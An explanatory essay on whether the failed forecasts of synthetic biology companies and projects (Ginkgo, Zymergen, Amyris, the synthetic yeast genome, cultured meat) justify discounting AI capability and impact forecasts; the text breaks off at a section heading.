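# Synthetic biology hype as a reason to discount AI capability forecasts

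## What is the argument from synthetic biology to doubting AI forecasts?

Synthetic biology is the effort to design and build organisms as engineers would, using standard parts and repeated cycles of design and testing. Its founders expected living cells to become as programmable as computers. Investors believed them for a while and valued one company in the field at $15 billion. *What's behind the synbio bust?* recounts how the share prices of Ginkgo Bioworks, Zymergen and Amyris all collapsed between 2021 and 2023. Artificial intelligence now attracts similar hopes and much more money. The argument is that if the promoters of programmable cells were so wrong, the promoters of AI probably are too. Its strength depends largely on which AI forecasts it is applied to and who made them.

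### Cells as computers

The term "synthetic biology" dates from 1974, but the field got going around 2000, when Tom Knight and Drew Endy popularised it at MIT, according to the microbe engineer Jens Plassmeier in Absci's *The state of AI and synthetic biology* (2023). Many of the early recruits were not biologists. Sophia Roosth, in e-flux's *Synthesis*, describes mechanical engineers, electrical engineers and computer scientists moving into the field at the end of the twentieth century. Knight himself was a computer engineer.

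The newcomers brought with them the idea of the standard part. An electronics designer can pick a resistor from a catalogue and trust its rating without knowing how the factory made it. Synthetic biologists wanted a similar catalogue of DNA parts, which they called BioBricks. One part might switch a gene on and another might make a cell glow, and anyone could join them in a new order and put the result into a bacterium. The aim, according to a definition Kahn quotes in *Synthetic Hype* (2010), was to program organisms "in the same way a computer scientist can program a computer", with DNA as the software and the cell as the machine that runs it.

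Ginkgo turned the picture into a business. Knight founded it in 2008 with four graduate students, including Jason Kelly, who became chief executive. It survived for several years on government grants and discarded laboratory equipment. In 2014 it joined Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme for start-ups, and learned to pitch biology as a branch of computing. MIT Technology Review's *Is Ginkgo’s synthetic-biology story worth $15 billion?* reports that Ginkgo's valuation reached $1 billion by 2017, $4.8 billion by 2019, and $15 billion in 2021, when the company arranged to list on the stock market by merging with a shell company. Its automated laboratories put many versions of a gene into yeast or other cells and tested which was best at a task such as turning sugar into a particular chemical. The client received a thimble-sized tube of cells and did the manufacturing itself. Kelly compared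 this to an app store in which the apps were cells and Ginkgo took a cut of the sales. By August 2021, Ginkgo's work had led to commercial production of three fragrance molecules.

Gude, who works in the industry, points out in *Synthetic biology in the era of AI* that Zymergen sold investors much the same idea, with machine learning as part of the pitch. Zymergen's main product was a biological film for foldable phones. Amyris nearly collapsed when its plan to sell biofuels for transport failed, and by 2021 it was making beauty ingredients and flavours instead, according to MIT Technology Review.

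### Inside view and outside view

Someone predicting when she will finish her Christmas shopping can list the presents, the shops and her free evenings and add up the hours. This is the inside view, which predicts a case from its own details and causes. She can instead ignore those details and look at how past years went. This is the outside view, which predicts a case from the record of its reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar to the present one. If she finished later than planned in eight of the last ten Decembers, the base rate of lateness (how often it occurred in the reference class) is 80%. She can also use past years to correct her plan. If she expected the shopping to take two evenings and it took three, the slippage was 1.5, the time taken divided by the time forecast. If 1.5 is typical for her, she should stretch this year's plan by half.

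In experiments, shoppers made better predictions when they asked how long their shopping took last time than when they pictured the details. This finding comes up in the comments on taw's LessWrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. One commenter, Roko, suggested that the method works because grouping cases by visible features also groups them, unintentionally, by the hidden features that determine how they turn out. Another objected that it works for shopping because this year's shopping resembles last year's about as closely as any two past years resemble each other. Different technologies are rarely that similar.

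Critics of synthetic biology had used both methods well before the shares fell. Kahn took the outside view in 2010 and worried that the excitement was the latest in "a long line of grand promises". Hoffman and Newman (2012) took the inside view in *Big Promises Backed by Bad Theory*, attacking the assumption that engineers can use standardised parts to remould something as complex as an organism with predictable results. Both criticisms hold up rather well for the companies.

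### The argument in steps

The case for doubting AI forecasts is an outside-view argument, and it runs like this:

1. Promoters of synthetic biology made promises with dates or figures attached.
2. The promises failed.
3. Promoters of AI resemble them in their incentives, their metaphors and their funding.
4. So anyone who hears a forecast about AI should discount it.

Step 4 covers far more than step 1 does. A promoter forecast is a prediction by someone who gains money, funding or standing if others believe it, while an independent forecast comes from someone with no such stake, such as a survey respondent. Forecasts also differ in subject. A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do in a defined test, while an impact forecast is about products, sales, jobs or other effects in the world. The argument starts mostly from promoters' impact forecasts but draws a conclusion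 about AI forecasts in general.

The argument also starts from few promises with dates. The clearest came in 2021, when the financiers taking Ginkgo public told investors that within four years the company would have 500 clients and generate billions of dollars in cash flow. Of the forecasts here, only this one has resolved, meaning that its date has passed and a reader can mark it right or wrong. In 2007 prominent synthetic biologists declared, in a statement Hoffman and Newman reproduce, that in fifty years their field would be "as pervasive and transformative as is electronics today", which nobody can judge until 2057. In 2020 the consultancy McKinsey reported that biotechnology projects then under way could add $2 trillion to $4 trillion to the economy, and that biological manufacturing might ultimately account for around 60% of the global economy's physical inputs. The Stanford Emerging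 Technology Review (2026) still repeats both figures, though the 60% figure has no deadline.

The argument rests mostly on the resemblance between the promoters of synthetic biology and those of AI, whose incentives are much the same. Kelly's stake at the merger price was worth well over $700 million. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) traces the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can) to the habits of venture capital, which backs unprofitable companies on the chance of enormous growth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is also a venture capitalist. Some of the promoters are the same people. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Kelly dismisses the internet and social media as meaningless for biotechnology and says that AI, this time, will change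 how scientists work.

The metaphors are less alike than they seem. Ginkgo called the growth in the number of organism designs it could test "Knight's Law", echoing Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the power of computer chips. Altman has promised "Moore's Law for everything", a slogan that *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places in a tradition of treating exponential progress as inevitable. But AI runs on the chips that Moore's law describes, while for yeast the law was only an analogy.

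Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI promises reach so far into a vague future that hardly anyone can check them now, and calls this "deep hype". If so, that would justify suspicion, but it would not provide a good base rate, because a promise that nobody can check cannot fail in the way that Ginkgo's did.

### A strong and a weak version

People who distrust AI forecasts on historical grounds tend to switch between two claims. The strong claim is that technologists systematically overpredict even when they have nothing to sell, so every forecast from people close to the technology should be discounted. The weak claim is that only promoters' forecasts should be discounted, not surveys of researchers or forecasting tournaments.

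Nobody seems to have published the full argument for discounting AI forecasts on the evidence of synthetic biology. The closest to the strong version is the work of the philosopher Nicholas Agar and the editor Stuart Whatley. Whatley and Agar (2025), in *Will Big AI save the world?*, apply to AGI what they call the horizon bias, a cultural tendency to "systematically overestimate the proximity of technologically driven outcomes". The bias is a failure of the inside view, in which someone lists the steps to a distant goal and the list looks complete but omits obstacles that nobody foresaw. Their examples include synthetic biology, through a 2022 report in which the Future Today Institute, a consultancy, announced that the field would make ageing a treatable condition. They criticise that prediction for having no date, which made it untestable, and do not present it as a failed forecast.

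Better evidence for the argument comes from outside synthetic biology. In *How to Think about Progress*, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) write that cancer researchers in the early 1970s expected to defeat the disease within five years, and that people remember the moon landing but forget the promises that failed. The point about memory is fair, but a collection of failures is also a biased sample. Measuring how often technologists overpredict requires a list of forecasts compiled without knowledge of their outcomes.

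Agar and Whatley, in *the blind spot that Silicon Valley hype-artists love to exploit*, also partly accept the weak version. They hold that the bias affects everyone but matters most in experts, especially those with something to sell. They allow that a breakthrough could come tomorrow, but compare the optimist to someone who buys a lottery ticket and bids on a mansion the same day, which is imprudent even if the ticket wins. taw's post is blunter. taw puts superhuman AI in the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, finds that such beliefs have a success rate of zero, and infers a very low probability.

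The weak version has more supporters. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* in 2023 that business futurists and analysts have "terrible track records", and told executives to be most careful with claims from consultancies, vendors and industry analysts. Vinsel was also suspicious of alarmed critics because they share the boosters' inflated idea of what the technology can do. In one example, Vinsel took the outside view of a new forecast by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. A 2016 study built on the same government database had forecast that automation would probably wipe out many jobs by 2030, but the trend over the next seven years did not bear that out, so Vinsel saw little reason to trust the new forecast. These arguments concern the technology's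 impact and do not involve synthetic biology. Vinsel also quotes Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Anyone who accepts that people underestimate long-run effects cannot hold the strong version without exceptions.

Jeffrey Funk, a former professor who writes on the economics of new technologies, bases the argument on financial incentives and sales. His 2019 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, lists those who profit from exaggeration, including universities and their press offices. It contrasts the US National Science Foundation's 2001 forecast of a $1 trillion nanotechnology market by 2015 with sales of graphene and carbon nanotubes far below $5 billion, though the forecast covered all of nanotechnology. The article was also sceptical of solar cells and electric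 cars, both of which have sold in far greater numbers since. *Blinded by the Hype*, by Vinsel and Funk, discusses genetic engineering, a field close to synthetic biology, and lists it with AI, nanotechnology and robotics as waves of hype that created no major job-producing industries. It put the AI market at $17 billion in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that figure is now badly out of date.

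Others draw the comparison without concluding that AI forecasts should be discounted. Gude, who has worked in synthetic biology since 2016, blames the bust on the idea of DNA as a programming language and thinks the idea appealed to Silicon Valley investors because they already had boundless hopes for AI. Gude concludes that biologists should use AI as a craftsman's tool, which is advice about biology rather than a forecast about AI. Despite its title, *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* expressly disclaims any prediction that AI will fail.

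### The main reply

The obvious answer is that AI has met or beaten many forecasts due within about three years, and synthetic biology's promoters could not say the same of their forecasts. Forecasters with little to gain have also moved their dates earlier, whereas the strong version of the argument would lead one to expect later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date given by surveyed experts moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. Someone who had pushed the 2022 answers later would have ended up further from the experts' 2023 median.

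The revised date of 2047 has not been tested, and it still lies about two decades after the survey, which is where predictions of human-level AI have usually put it. AI also has its own missed predictions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists self-driving cars twice, for 1958 and 2016. A forecaster who can consult AI's own hits and misses has less need of biology's record. But forecasting AGI is closer to planning something one has never done before, and in that case another field's record might help.

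## What did synthetic biologists forecast, and what happened?

Synthetic biologists have set dates and checkable outcomes for their technical goals more often than for their commercial ones, and one group in the field has graded its own past predictions.

### The field's own roadmap

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) is a US group of academic and industrial researchers, founded in 2016 and supported by the National Science Foundation. In June 2019 it published a roadmap with milestones for two, five, ten and twenty years ahead. The milestones cover making and editing DNA, designing molecules and the genetic circuits built from them, engineering whole cells and mixed communities of cells, and data science. EBRC (2023) graded the milestones due in 2021.

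About 75 people took part, some of whom had helped write the roadmap. Forty-two of them answered surveys on whether researchers had reached each milestone, were still working on it or had fallen behind. Students and postdocs discussed the same questions in small groups, and each of the four areas had a workshop. The project's leaders also searched for papers, patents and products that showed progress. Each milestone then got one of four grades: minimal progress, modest progress, significant progress, or achieved or close to complete.

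DNA engineering did best, with four of its seven milestones getting the top grade and the other three the next one down. One target was to make a million strands of DNA, each 200 letters long, with fewer than one error per 500 letters. By then Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, was reporting strands of up to 300 letters with one error per 2,000 letters. Researchers could also reliably assemble pieces 10,000 letters long and change any single letter in the genome of a standard laboratory organism. They were not as far along in switching genes on or off for long periods.

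Progress on molecules and circuits was more uneven. One milestone called for software that could predict the shapes of medium-sized proteins and RNA molecules from their sequences, with a success rate above 50%. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, met the protein part in a 2020 competition, where it predicted about 60% of the proteins correctly. Nobody had done the same for RNA, so the full milestone remained unmet. Cell engineering advanced steadily and in places ahead of schedule, though researchers had made only modest progress in controlling how different species signal to each other.

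Researchers met none of the ten data science milestones. One was software that could find a biological route to any organic molecule. Another, which got the lowest possible grade, was a working system for universities and companies to discuss what data they needed from each other.

The two-year milestones were easy by design. EBRC describes them as the expected results of research that was already under way or proposed when it drafted the roadmap. People ought to do well at predicting the results of their own funded projects two years out, so the good results in DNA engineering are weak evidence of foresight. The score of zero out of ten in data science is more surprising. The pandemic disrupted laboratories in both fields during those two years, so it does not by itself explain the difference.

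EBRC also graded its own forecasts. It offers the roadmap to funders and policymakers as a guide to investment, so these are a promoter's forecasts of capability. The grading is inconsistent. EBRC writes that researchers had reached the milestone on designing DNA sequences that are both easy to make and functional, and a few lines later says that gaps remain and gives it the second-highest grade. In data science, it gave the same grade to a milestone on automated evolution of proteins but counted that one as unmet. Many of the researchers it consulted thought progress on that milestone was only modest. EBRC overruled them after finding papers that it suspected they had not heard of. It also acknowledges accepting a single laboratory's result as evidence that the field had reached a milestone. If only the top grade counts as met, researchers met four of the seven DNA engineering milestones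 and none of the ten in data science.

The five-year milestones would be a much better test, since EBRC deliberately made them more speculative. They fell due in 2024, but EBRC does not seem to have published a score for them. Its website was still presenting the two-year assessment in October 2024, when EBRC released *Engineering Biology for Space Health* (2024). There is an outlook from 2021 and 2022, but it is itself a forecast and still needs to be checked against results. In it, EBRC judged that three of the seven main DNA capabilities were on or ahead of schedule and none was behind, while six of eight in data science were behind. It also doubted that gene editors would reach the 2024 target of routine use with unintended changes below 0.001%.

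### The synthetic yeast genome

Sc2.0, a single large project, is a cleaner test. In 2006 an international consortium began redesigning the whole genome of baker's yeast, which has about 12 million letters of DNA on 16 chromosomes. The consortium planned to build each chromosome separately, check that yeast could live with it, and then combine all 16 in one cell.

By March 2017, the consortium building a synthetic yeast genome had finished six chromosomes. WAMC's *Scientists Closer To Creating A Fully Synthetic Yeast Genome* (2017) reported that it was on track to finish the genome by the end of that year. Jef Boeke, the New York University geneticist who led the project, said the team was "chugging along toward that goal". A year later, *Yeast 2.0* (Pretorius and Boeke, 2018) put completion at the end of 2018 "or soon thereafter", and suggested that historians might remember 2018 as the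 year the first synthetic genome of a complex cell became real.

The work took far longer. In November 2023, NYU Langone's *Researchers Assemble Nine Synthetic Yeast Chromosomes* (2023) announced eight more chromosomes and said the team had already assembled the last two and expected to publish them before the end of the year. The final one, synXVI, was published in January 2025. Goold and colleagues (2025) describe in *Construction and iterative redesign of synXVI* how they found and repaired the faults that made yeast carrying it grow poorly.

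Bringing the chromosomes together has been slow as well. The team first crossed partly synthetic strains and searched the offspring for cells that had inherited both sets of synthetic chromosomes, producing a cell with about 31% synthetic DNA. A faster method then raised the share to more than half, as *Yeast with more than 50% synthetic genome is created in the lab* (2023) reports. Hugh Goold said in The Biologist's *Synthesising success* (2025) that the merging was still under way and that nobody yet knew how healthy the full synthetic cell would be. In May 2026, *One Yeast, Sixteen Synthetic Chromosomes, Infinite Possibilities* (Archer, Walker and colleagues) still described the complete cell as "within reach".

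The 2017 forecast allowed about ten months. The last chromosome took nearly eight years, about 10 times as long as forecast. The complete cell was still unfinished in May 2026, by which time the ratio had passed 11. Such ratios exaggerate delays when the forecast is short. Measured from the project's start in 2006, the chromosomes took about eighteen and a half years instead of the planned eleven and a half, a ratio of only 1.6. The higher ratio is fairer here because the consortium made its forecast in 2017, after finishing the first six chromosomes. Those six had taken eleven years, and it allowed ten months for the other ten. Different laboratories were building the chromosomes in parallel, so this comparison is somewhat unfair, but an outside view would still have cast doubt on the forecast.

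The people who knew the yeast work best made a capability forecast with a clear test and a horizon of less than a year, and they missed by years. EBRC's milestones were easier to hit partly because any laboratory in the world could reach them by any method, while the yeast deadline depended on one consortium finishing every part.

### Sales

Market forecasts have done worse. In 2011 BCC Research, a company that sells market reports, put worldwide sales of synthetic biology at $1.6 billion and forecast $10.8 billion by 2016. A later edition of its report put 2016 sales at $3.9 billion. The increase was $2.3 billion, a quarter of the $9.2 billion predicted. Sales had grown by about 20% a year, faster than in most industries, but the forecast required more than 45%. BCC's later editions forecast similar sales for later years. The 2014 edition predicted $11.8 billion by 2018, and the 2017 edition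 predicted $11.4 billion by 2021.

BCC had no direct stake in yeast or bacteria, so it was the closest to an independent forecaster in this part of the record. But it still had a reason to forecast fast growth, because reports on fast-growing markets are easier to sell.

The comparison is also rough because BCC changed what it counted between editions. In *Synthetic biology 2020–2030*, the MIT bioengineer Christopher Voigt (2020) picked six products to show what the field had achieved, including Januvia, Merck's diabetes drug, which had $1.35 billion in annual sales. Merck makes it with the help of an enzyme that scientists redesigned for the job, but the drug works the same whether chemists or enzymes make it. Its sales alone equal about a third of BCC's whole market for 2016, so a forecast can turn out right or wrong depending on whether products like it are included. Still, the shortfall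 in BCC's forecast is so large that a change in definitions probably explains only part of it.

### The companies

In October 2020, Meng and Ellis asked in *The second decade of synthetic biology* whether the field had lived up to the hype of 2010. They could point to considerable technical progress. In 2010, critics doubted that anyone could engineer cells the way electricians wire circuits, because a genetic part that worked in one strain of bacteria often failed in another. By 2016, Voigt's group had published Cello, a program that turns a description of a logic circuit into DNA that implements it in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. This was close to what the field's founders had promised, though only in one organism.

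However, Meng and Ellis named the "proliferation and valuations" of the field's hundreds of companies as the single biggest achievement that justified the hype. This was strange evidence, because a company's valuation is its investors' forecast of future profits. Meng and Ellis were using one forecast to confirm another, and the investors' forecast failed within three years.

Scientists from Berkeley founded Amyris in 2003, and its early success was a yeast that made an ingredient of the malaria drug artemisinin. The drug company Sanofi took the process into production but later gave it up because, as Voigt notes, it cost more than extracting the drug from the plant. Amyris used similar chemistry to make farnesene, an oil that it could turn into diesel. It listed on the stock market in September 2010 at $16 a share and told investors to expect 40 to 50 million litres of farnesene in 2012.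 In February 2012 it withdrew the target, and its shares fell sharply. It spent the next decade on cosmetics and sweeteners, and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2023.

Zymergen fell faster. It listed in April 2021, raising $500 million at a valuation of about $3 billion on the promise of Hyaline, a transparent film for foldable phones. In early August it told investors that customers were having trouble with the film, that the market was smaller than it had thought, and that it expected no product revenue that year. The chief executive left, and the shares lost about three-quarters of their value in a day. Ginkgo agreed to buy the company in 2022 for about $300 million, and what remained of Zymergen went bankrupt in October 2023. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Zymergen had misled investors about its prospects, and the company agreed to a $30 million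 penalty.

Ginkgo survived, but it fell far short of its financiers' forecast. They had predicted billions of dollars in cash flow, and the company lost more than $500 million in 2024. That August it merged every forty of its shares into one to keep the price high enough for the New York Stock Exchange. By then its market value was a few per cent of the original $15 billion. Its revenue looked healthy for a while, but in 2021 and 2022 most of it came from Covid-19 testing, which had little to do with the app store for cells that investors thought they were buying.

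The three companies are a biased sample because people remember them for collapsing. A fairer test would start from a list made before anyone knew the results.

### Voigt's six products

Voigt's article is close to such a list. It appeared in December 2020, a few months before the crash, and names six products that were on sale or about to be. Voigt chose them to show off the field's tools, so they should have done better than a random sample of the field's products.

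| Product and maker | What Voigt reported in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Burger (Impossible Foods), with a blood-like protein from engineered yeast | In over 30,000 restaurants and 15,000 grocery stores | Stayed on sale |
| Januvia (Merck), a diabetes drug made with a redesigned enzyme | $1.35 billion in annual sales | Stayed in wide use |
| Hyaline (Zymergen), a film for electronics | Due in consumer products in early 2021 | Never earned meaningful revenue |
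| PROVEN (Pivot Bio), bacteria that supply corn with nitrogen | On 250,000 acres, with millions planned for 2021 | Spread to millions of acres, with disputed benefits |
| Kymriah (Novartis), a cancer therapy made from the patient's own immune cells | 83% remission in patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned | Stayed on the market, with sales falling after 2021 as rivals gained ground |
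| Calyno (Calyxt), a soybean oil from gene-edited plants | On about 100,000 acres | Calyxt wound down its soybean business in 2021 and merged with another company in 2023 |

Four of the six products lasted, which is a decent result for new products. But the two that sold best in 2020 were medicines from large drug companies, and Januvia alone brought in about two-thirds of Voigt's roughly $2 billion total for all six. Merck had been selling Januvia since 2006, before it adopted the new enzyme. Hyaline and Calyno, from young companies built around the new methods, were gone within about a year. Pivot Bio, also a young company, reached its expected acreage, but university trials across the American Midwest found in 2023 that products of this type rarely raised corn yields.

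Voigt declared ties to half the list, having founded Pivot Bio, sat on Zymergen's scientific advisory board and done research funded by Novartis. Voigt also advised Synlogic, which was testing engineered gut bacteria as a treatment for an inherited metabolic disorder. The article cites this work as a sign of what was coming, but Synlogic stopped its final-stage trial in 2024.

Voigt also suggested in the article that a mustard green from Pairwise or a corn from Corteva could become the first food made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reach consumers, in 2021. A Japanese company released the first one, a tomato, that year. Pairwise's greens did not go on sale in the United States until 2023.

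Two of Voigt's predictions are for 2030. The first is that the reader will very probably have eaten, worn, used or been treated with a product of synthetic biology by then. This is almost certain to come true, given how many people take Januvia. The second is that a similar article in 2030 "could require" coverage of hundreds of products, if not thousands. This prediction is more informative, but the word "could" makes it hard to prove wrong.

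### Cultured meat

Cultured meat is animal tissue that companies grow from cells in tanks. It doesn't have to involve redesigned DNA, so it is more a related field than a branch of synthetic biology. But its promoters made similar promises to similar investors, and they made enough dated promises for someone to tally.

Dullaghan collected 273 predictions for *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. Of these, 186 came from a 2021 article in the magazine Mother Jones, which gathered public statements, mostly by cultured meat companies and a handful of researchers. Another 11 came from Animal Charity Evaluators, and Dullaghan found the other 76 while researching a related project. By the end of 2021, 90 predictions that cultured meat would be on the market had resolved. Ten were right, including only one of the 25 that resolved at the end of that year. The other 80 had all expected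 cultured meat too early.

Even the correct forecasts are not very impressive. The first nine all depended on one event in December 2020, when Eat Just began selling chicken nuggets at a loss at a restaurant in Singapore. Three of the nine predicted only that a product was "at least" some number of years away, so any later date would also have made them correct. Another was Eat Just's announcement that it would sell the nuggets that week. That leaves five real successes, and one of these was for a "commercially viable" product, which nuggets sold at a loss arguably are not. No forecast in the collection made more than seven years ahead was correct.

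The 89% failure rate probably overstates how wrong informed people were in general. Dullaghan warns that the collected claims are probably not representative, and that many are too vague to score with confidence. In response to the count, the futurist Anders Sandberg suspected a publication bias, because people who think a technology is impossible or very distant tend not to give dates. Reporters also call companies, and a company with a launch date gives them a story. The rate is a fair measure of the dates that companies gave to the press, which are the dates most people hear.

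Users of Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts for points, had less to gain. They expected meat that was at least 20% cultured to sell for $3 per 100 grams or less sometime between 2022 and 2027. That period has a year left.

### Milestones and promises

Forecasts of near-term technical milestones held up much better than promises about products and markets. In DNA engineering, researchers fully met four of seven milestones and came close on the rest, while BCC's market reached little more than a third of its forecast size and about one in nine cultured meat dates were met. Part of this gap reflects the choice of questions, since EBRC asked about work already under way and cultured meat companies were asked about products that did not exist. Technical forecasts did less well in data science and worst on the yeast genome, where experts missed a ten-month deadline by more than seven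 years. Almost everyone who made these forecasts stood to gain from them, so synthetic biology offers a fairly good base rate for promoters' impact forecasts, a thin and mixed one for their capability forecasts, and almost no evidence about how independent forecasters would have done.

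## Why did the promises miss, and do the same causes act on AI?

Synthetic biology's missed forecasts are a reason to discount AI forecasts only if the same causes of error apply to AI. Six causes explain most of the misses. Some apply to AI today, mostly to forecasts of its impact, and others barely apply.

### The need for money

Early in 2021, two teams inside Zymergen estimated the market for Hyaline, its film for phone screens. The finance team, which was preparing to list the company on the stock market, estimated that the display market for Hyaline had been worth over $1 billion in 2020, and the prospectus used that figure. The sales team, which dealt with the customers, estimated $42 million to $100 million for 2021.

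SEC (2024), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case, explains the gap. More than 99% of the billion came from two uses, rigid touch sensors and fingerprint readers, for which Zymergen had already tried and failed to sell the film. The finance team assumed a price of $100 per square metre for those uses, when the dominant films cost about $20. The sales team's most confident revenue forecasts were 60–70% below what management had projected the previous September. The finance team asked for higher ones, so the sales team added about $740 million to its forecasts for 2022 to 2025. The finance team then raised them again and described the result to stock analysts as "conservative". Zymergen was running through its cash, and it had originally planned to go public only after Hyaline was earning substantial revenue. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

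But even the sales team's cautious figures had Hyaline earning money, and Zymergen dropped the product in November 2021. An honest forecast would have been much closer but still too high. Hanson and de Lorenzo (2023), in *Synthetic Biology*, complain that advocates promise green jet fuel or carbon removal without roughly calculating how much an organism could supply and how fast. They think overspecialised scientific training helps such hype persist.

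AI companies need money on a far larger scale. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, and investors who pay that much are mostly buying a forecast. The incentive is visible in the shareholder reports of Ginkgo Bioworks, which now sells laboratories that AI can run. The company's 2026 letter calls it "the best company in the world" for making biotechnology cheaper and faster every year, but the company warns in the risk list of the annual report that follows that it may never be profitable.

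Outsiders can check claims about AI capabilities more easily. Investors could not see Zymergen's list of customers, so they had no way to test its billion-dollar forecast. Anyone with access to an AI model can try it on new problems within days of its release. A company can still pick flattering tests or train on the questions, but if its capability forecast for next year is inflated, users will discover this soon after the model comes out. An AI company's revenue forecast is harder to check because, like Zymergen's, it depends on private contracts.

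### Cheap DNA and expensive products

Synthetic biologists had a price curve that looked like the ones in computing. *dna synthesis cost data* (Carlson, 2022) reports that making a gene to order cost $4 per base (one letter of DNA) in 2003 and 2 cents in 2017, so the price of a 1,500-letter gene fell from $6,000 to $30. These curves became known as Carlson curves, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil cited them.

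Carlson himself thinks the comparison with Moore's law breaks down where it matters for sales. A better chip contains more transistors, so cheaper transistors lead to better chips. A yeast strain's new DNA has to be made only once, because the cells copy it as they multiply. The cost of the product comes from sugar, tanks, energy and purification, and even free DNA would not reduce it. *Closing the Loop with Gates* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts purification alone at 20–60% of manufacturing costs in fermentation.

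Meng and Ellis credit cheap DNA synthesis and sequencing with letting laboratories test hundreds of thousands of designs in one experiment. But developing a product still took a great deal of labour. *A machine learning Automated Recommendation Tool for synthetic biology* gives 150 person-years for Amyris's malaria drug ingredient and 575 for DuPont's propanediol, the raw material of a fabric. Prices have also levelled off, judging by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which describes the past decade's improvements in commercial gene synthesis as modest.

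AI is much closer to the chip than to the yeast, because its product is a model's answers, and every answer uses computation, so cheaper computation makes the product cheaper. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Cheaper AI answers may not make finished work much cheaper, because an answer is often only part of the work. A law firm that pays a hundredth as much for a draft contract still pays the lawyer who checks it. If checking makes up most of the cost, cheaper drafts will do little to lower the firm's prices, just as cheaper DNA did little to lower the price of biodiesel.

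### The steps after the laboratory

Hyaline was a strange product for a synthetic biology company because no microbe had made its key ingredient. Zymergen developed the film with Sumitomo Chemical. ICIS's *Zymergen aims to accelerate biopolymers development and scale-up* (2021) reports that the film launched in December 2020 with that ingredient bought from another company, and that fermentation was to come later. In April 2021 a co-founder told ICIS that he expected sizeable orders soon. That August, customers reported trouble fitting the film into their own manufacturing, according to Greenwood's *Stock of US biotech firm Zymergen falls 76% on product sales warning* (2021).

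*What's behind the synbio bust?* traces this to the way Zymergen divided the work. The company designed yeast strains and left contractors to grow the yeast, extract the molecule and make the film, so it had few options when samples failed quality tests. The field's most notorious failure is therefore good evidence about forecasts that ignore manufacturing, but weak evidence about whether engineered microbes can make what their designers intend, because microbes never made this product.

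*Clean manufacturing powered by biology* (Hill, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), written by Amyris staff, describes how the company moved nine products into large plants through more than thirty transfers. It cites a recommendation that a dozen specialists spend six months preparing for a typical start-up, which could cost $2 million or more. Amyris itself matched the effort to the risk, and sent one person when only the yeast strain was new. Unexpected problems were often mundane, such as a raw material that arrived in the wrong chemical form or an incubator that drifted off temperature. The paper also reports that designing strains had become faster than the rest of the work of getting a product to market.

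He and colleagues are more pessimistic about scaling up. In a tank of 100 cubic metres, oxygen and sugar levels vary from place to place, and cells that have stopped making the product can outgrow those that still make it, so strains that do well in a laboratory flask often disappoint. In Amyris's own data, laboratory results matched factory results on average, apparently because its staff had reproduced the factory's conditions at small scale. This is the company's account of its own work, mostly with baker's yeast, but it suggests that scale-up is a difficult problem with known solutions, though solving it did not save Amyris.

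An AI capability forecast has no equivalent step. The developer trains the model and tests it, and the thousandth copy works like the first. A forecast of AI's impact does have one, because AI companies, like Ginkgo with its tube of cells, hand over something that the customer must fit into existing work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though models already scored well on programming tests. METR said in February 2026 that newer tools probably did speed programmers up, so in this case the workplace gains may have lagged the test scores by a year or so, but a forecast of savings in 2025 would still have been wrong.

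### Diesel and palm oil

Amyris also had to compete with oil companies. A chemical plant pays for the materials and energy of a reaction, while a fermentation plant must also keep the yeast alive and separate the product from it. *What's behind the synbio bust?* concludes that petrochemistry is invariably cheaper for simple molecules, and that fermentation makes sense only for complex ones that chemists cannot make another way. Amyris had started with a drug worth around $150 a kilogram, and, as *Sustainable Production of Microbial Isoprenoid Derived Advanced Biojet Fuels* points out, it adapted the same yeast to make a fuel ingredient that would sell for far less. It supplied fuel for buses in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo at a loss, even with a public subsidy. Ginkgo's fragrance business had a similar problem, since chemists have been able to make the peach scent cheaply for about a century.

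Anyone could have predicted some of this by calculating the costs. *Using techno-economic modelling to determine the minimum cost possible* puts the lowest possible price of a microbial substitute for palm oil at $1,200 a tonne, assuming the largest possible tank, the cheapest sugar and a hypothetical microbe working at the limits of biology. In October 2019 palm oil cost $591 a tonne and rapeseed oil $909. Palm oil rose above $1,200 for a while in 2021 and 2022, but no real plant could match the ideal one, and *The history, state of the art and future prospects for oleaginous yeast* estimates $1,300 to $9,900 a tonne for more realistic plants.

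The need to compete on price doesn't affect capability forecasts, because a model that proves a theorem has proved it whatever a mathematician would have charged. It does affect impact forecasts, but AI usually competes with human labour, which is expensive, whereas Amyris was trying to undercut one of the cheapest liquids in the world. AI has a harder time against ordinary software that already does a job well, such as running a payroll.

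AI models also face cheap competition from other AI models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and inexpensive model in January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The release weakened some companies' sales forecasts while supporting forecasts of rapid AI progress, which is a reason to judge the two kinds of forecast separately.

### Parts that changed when combined

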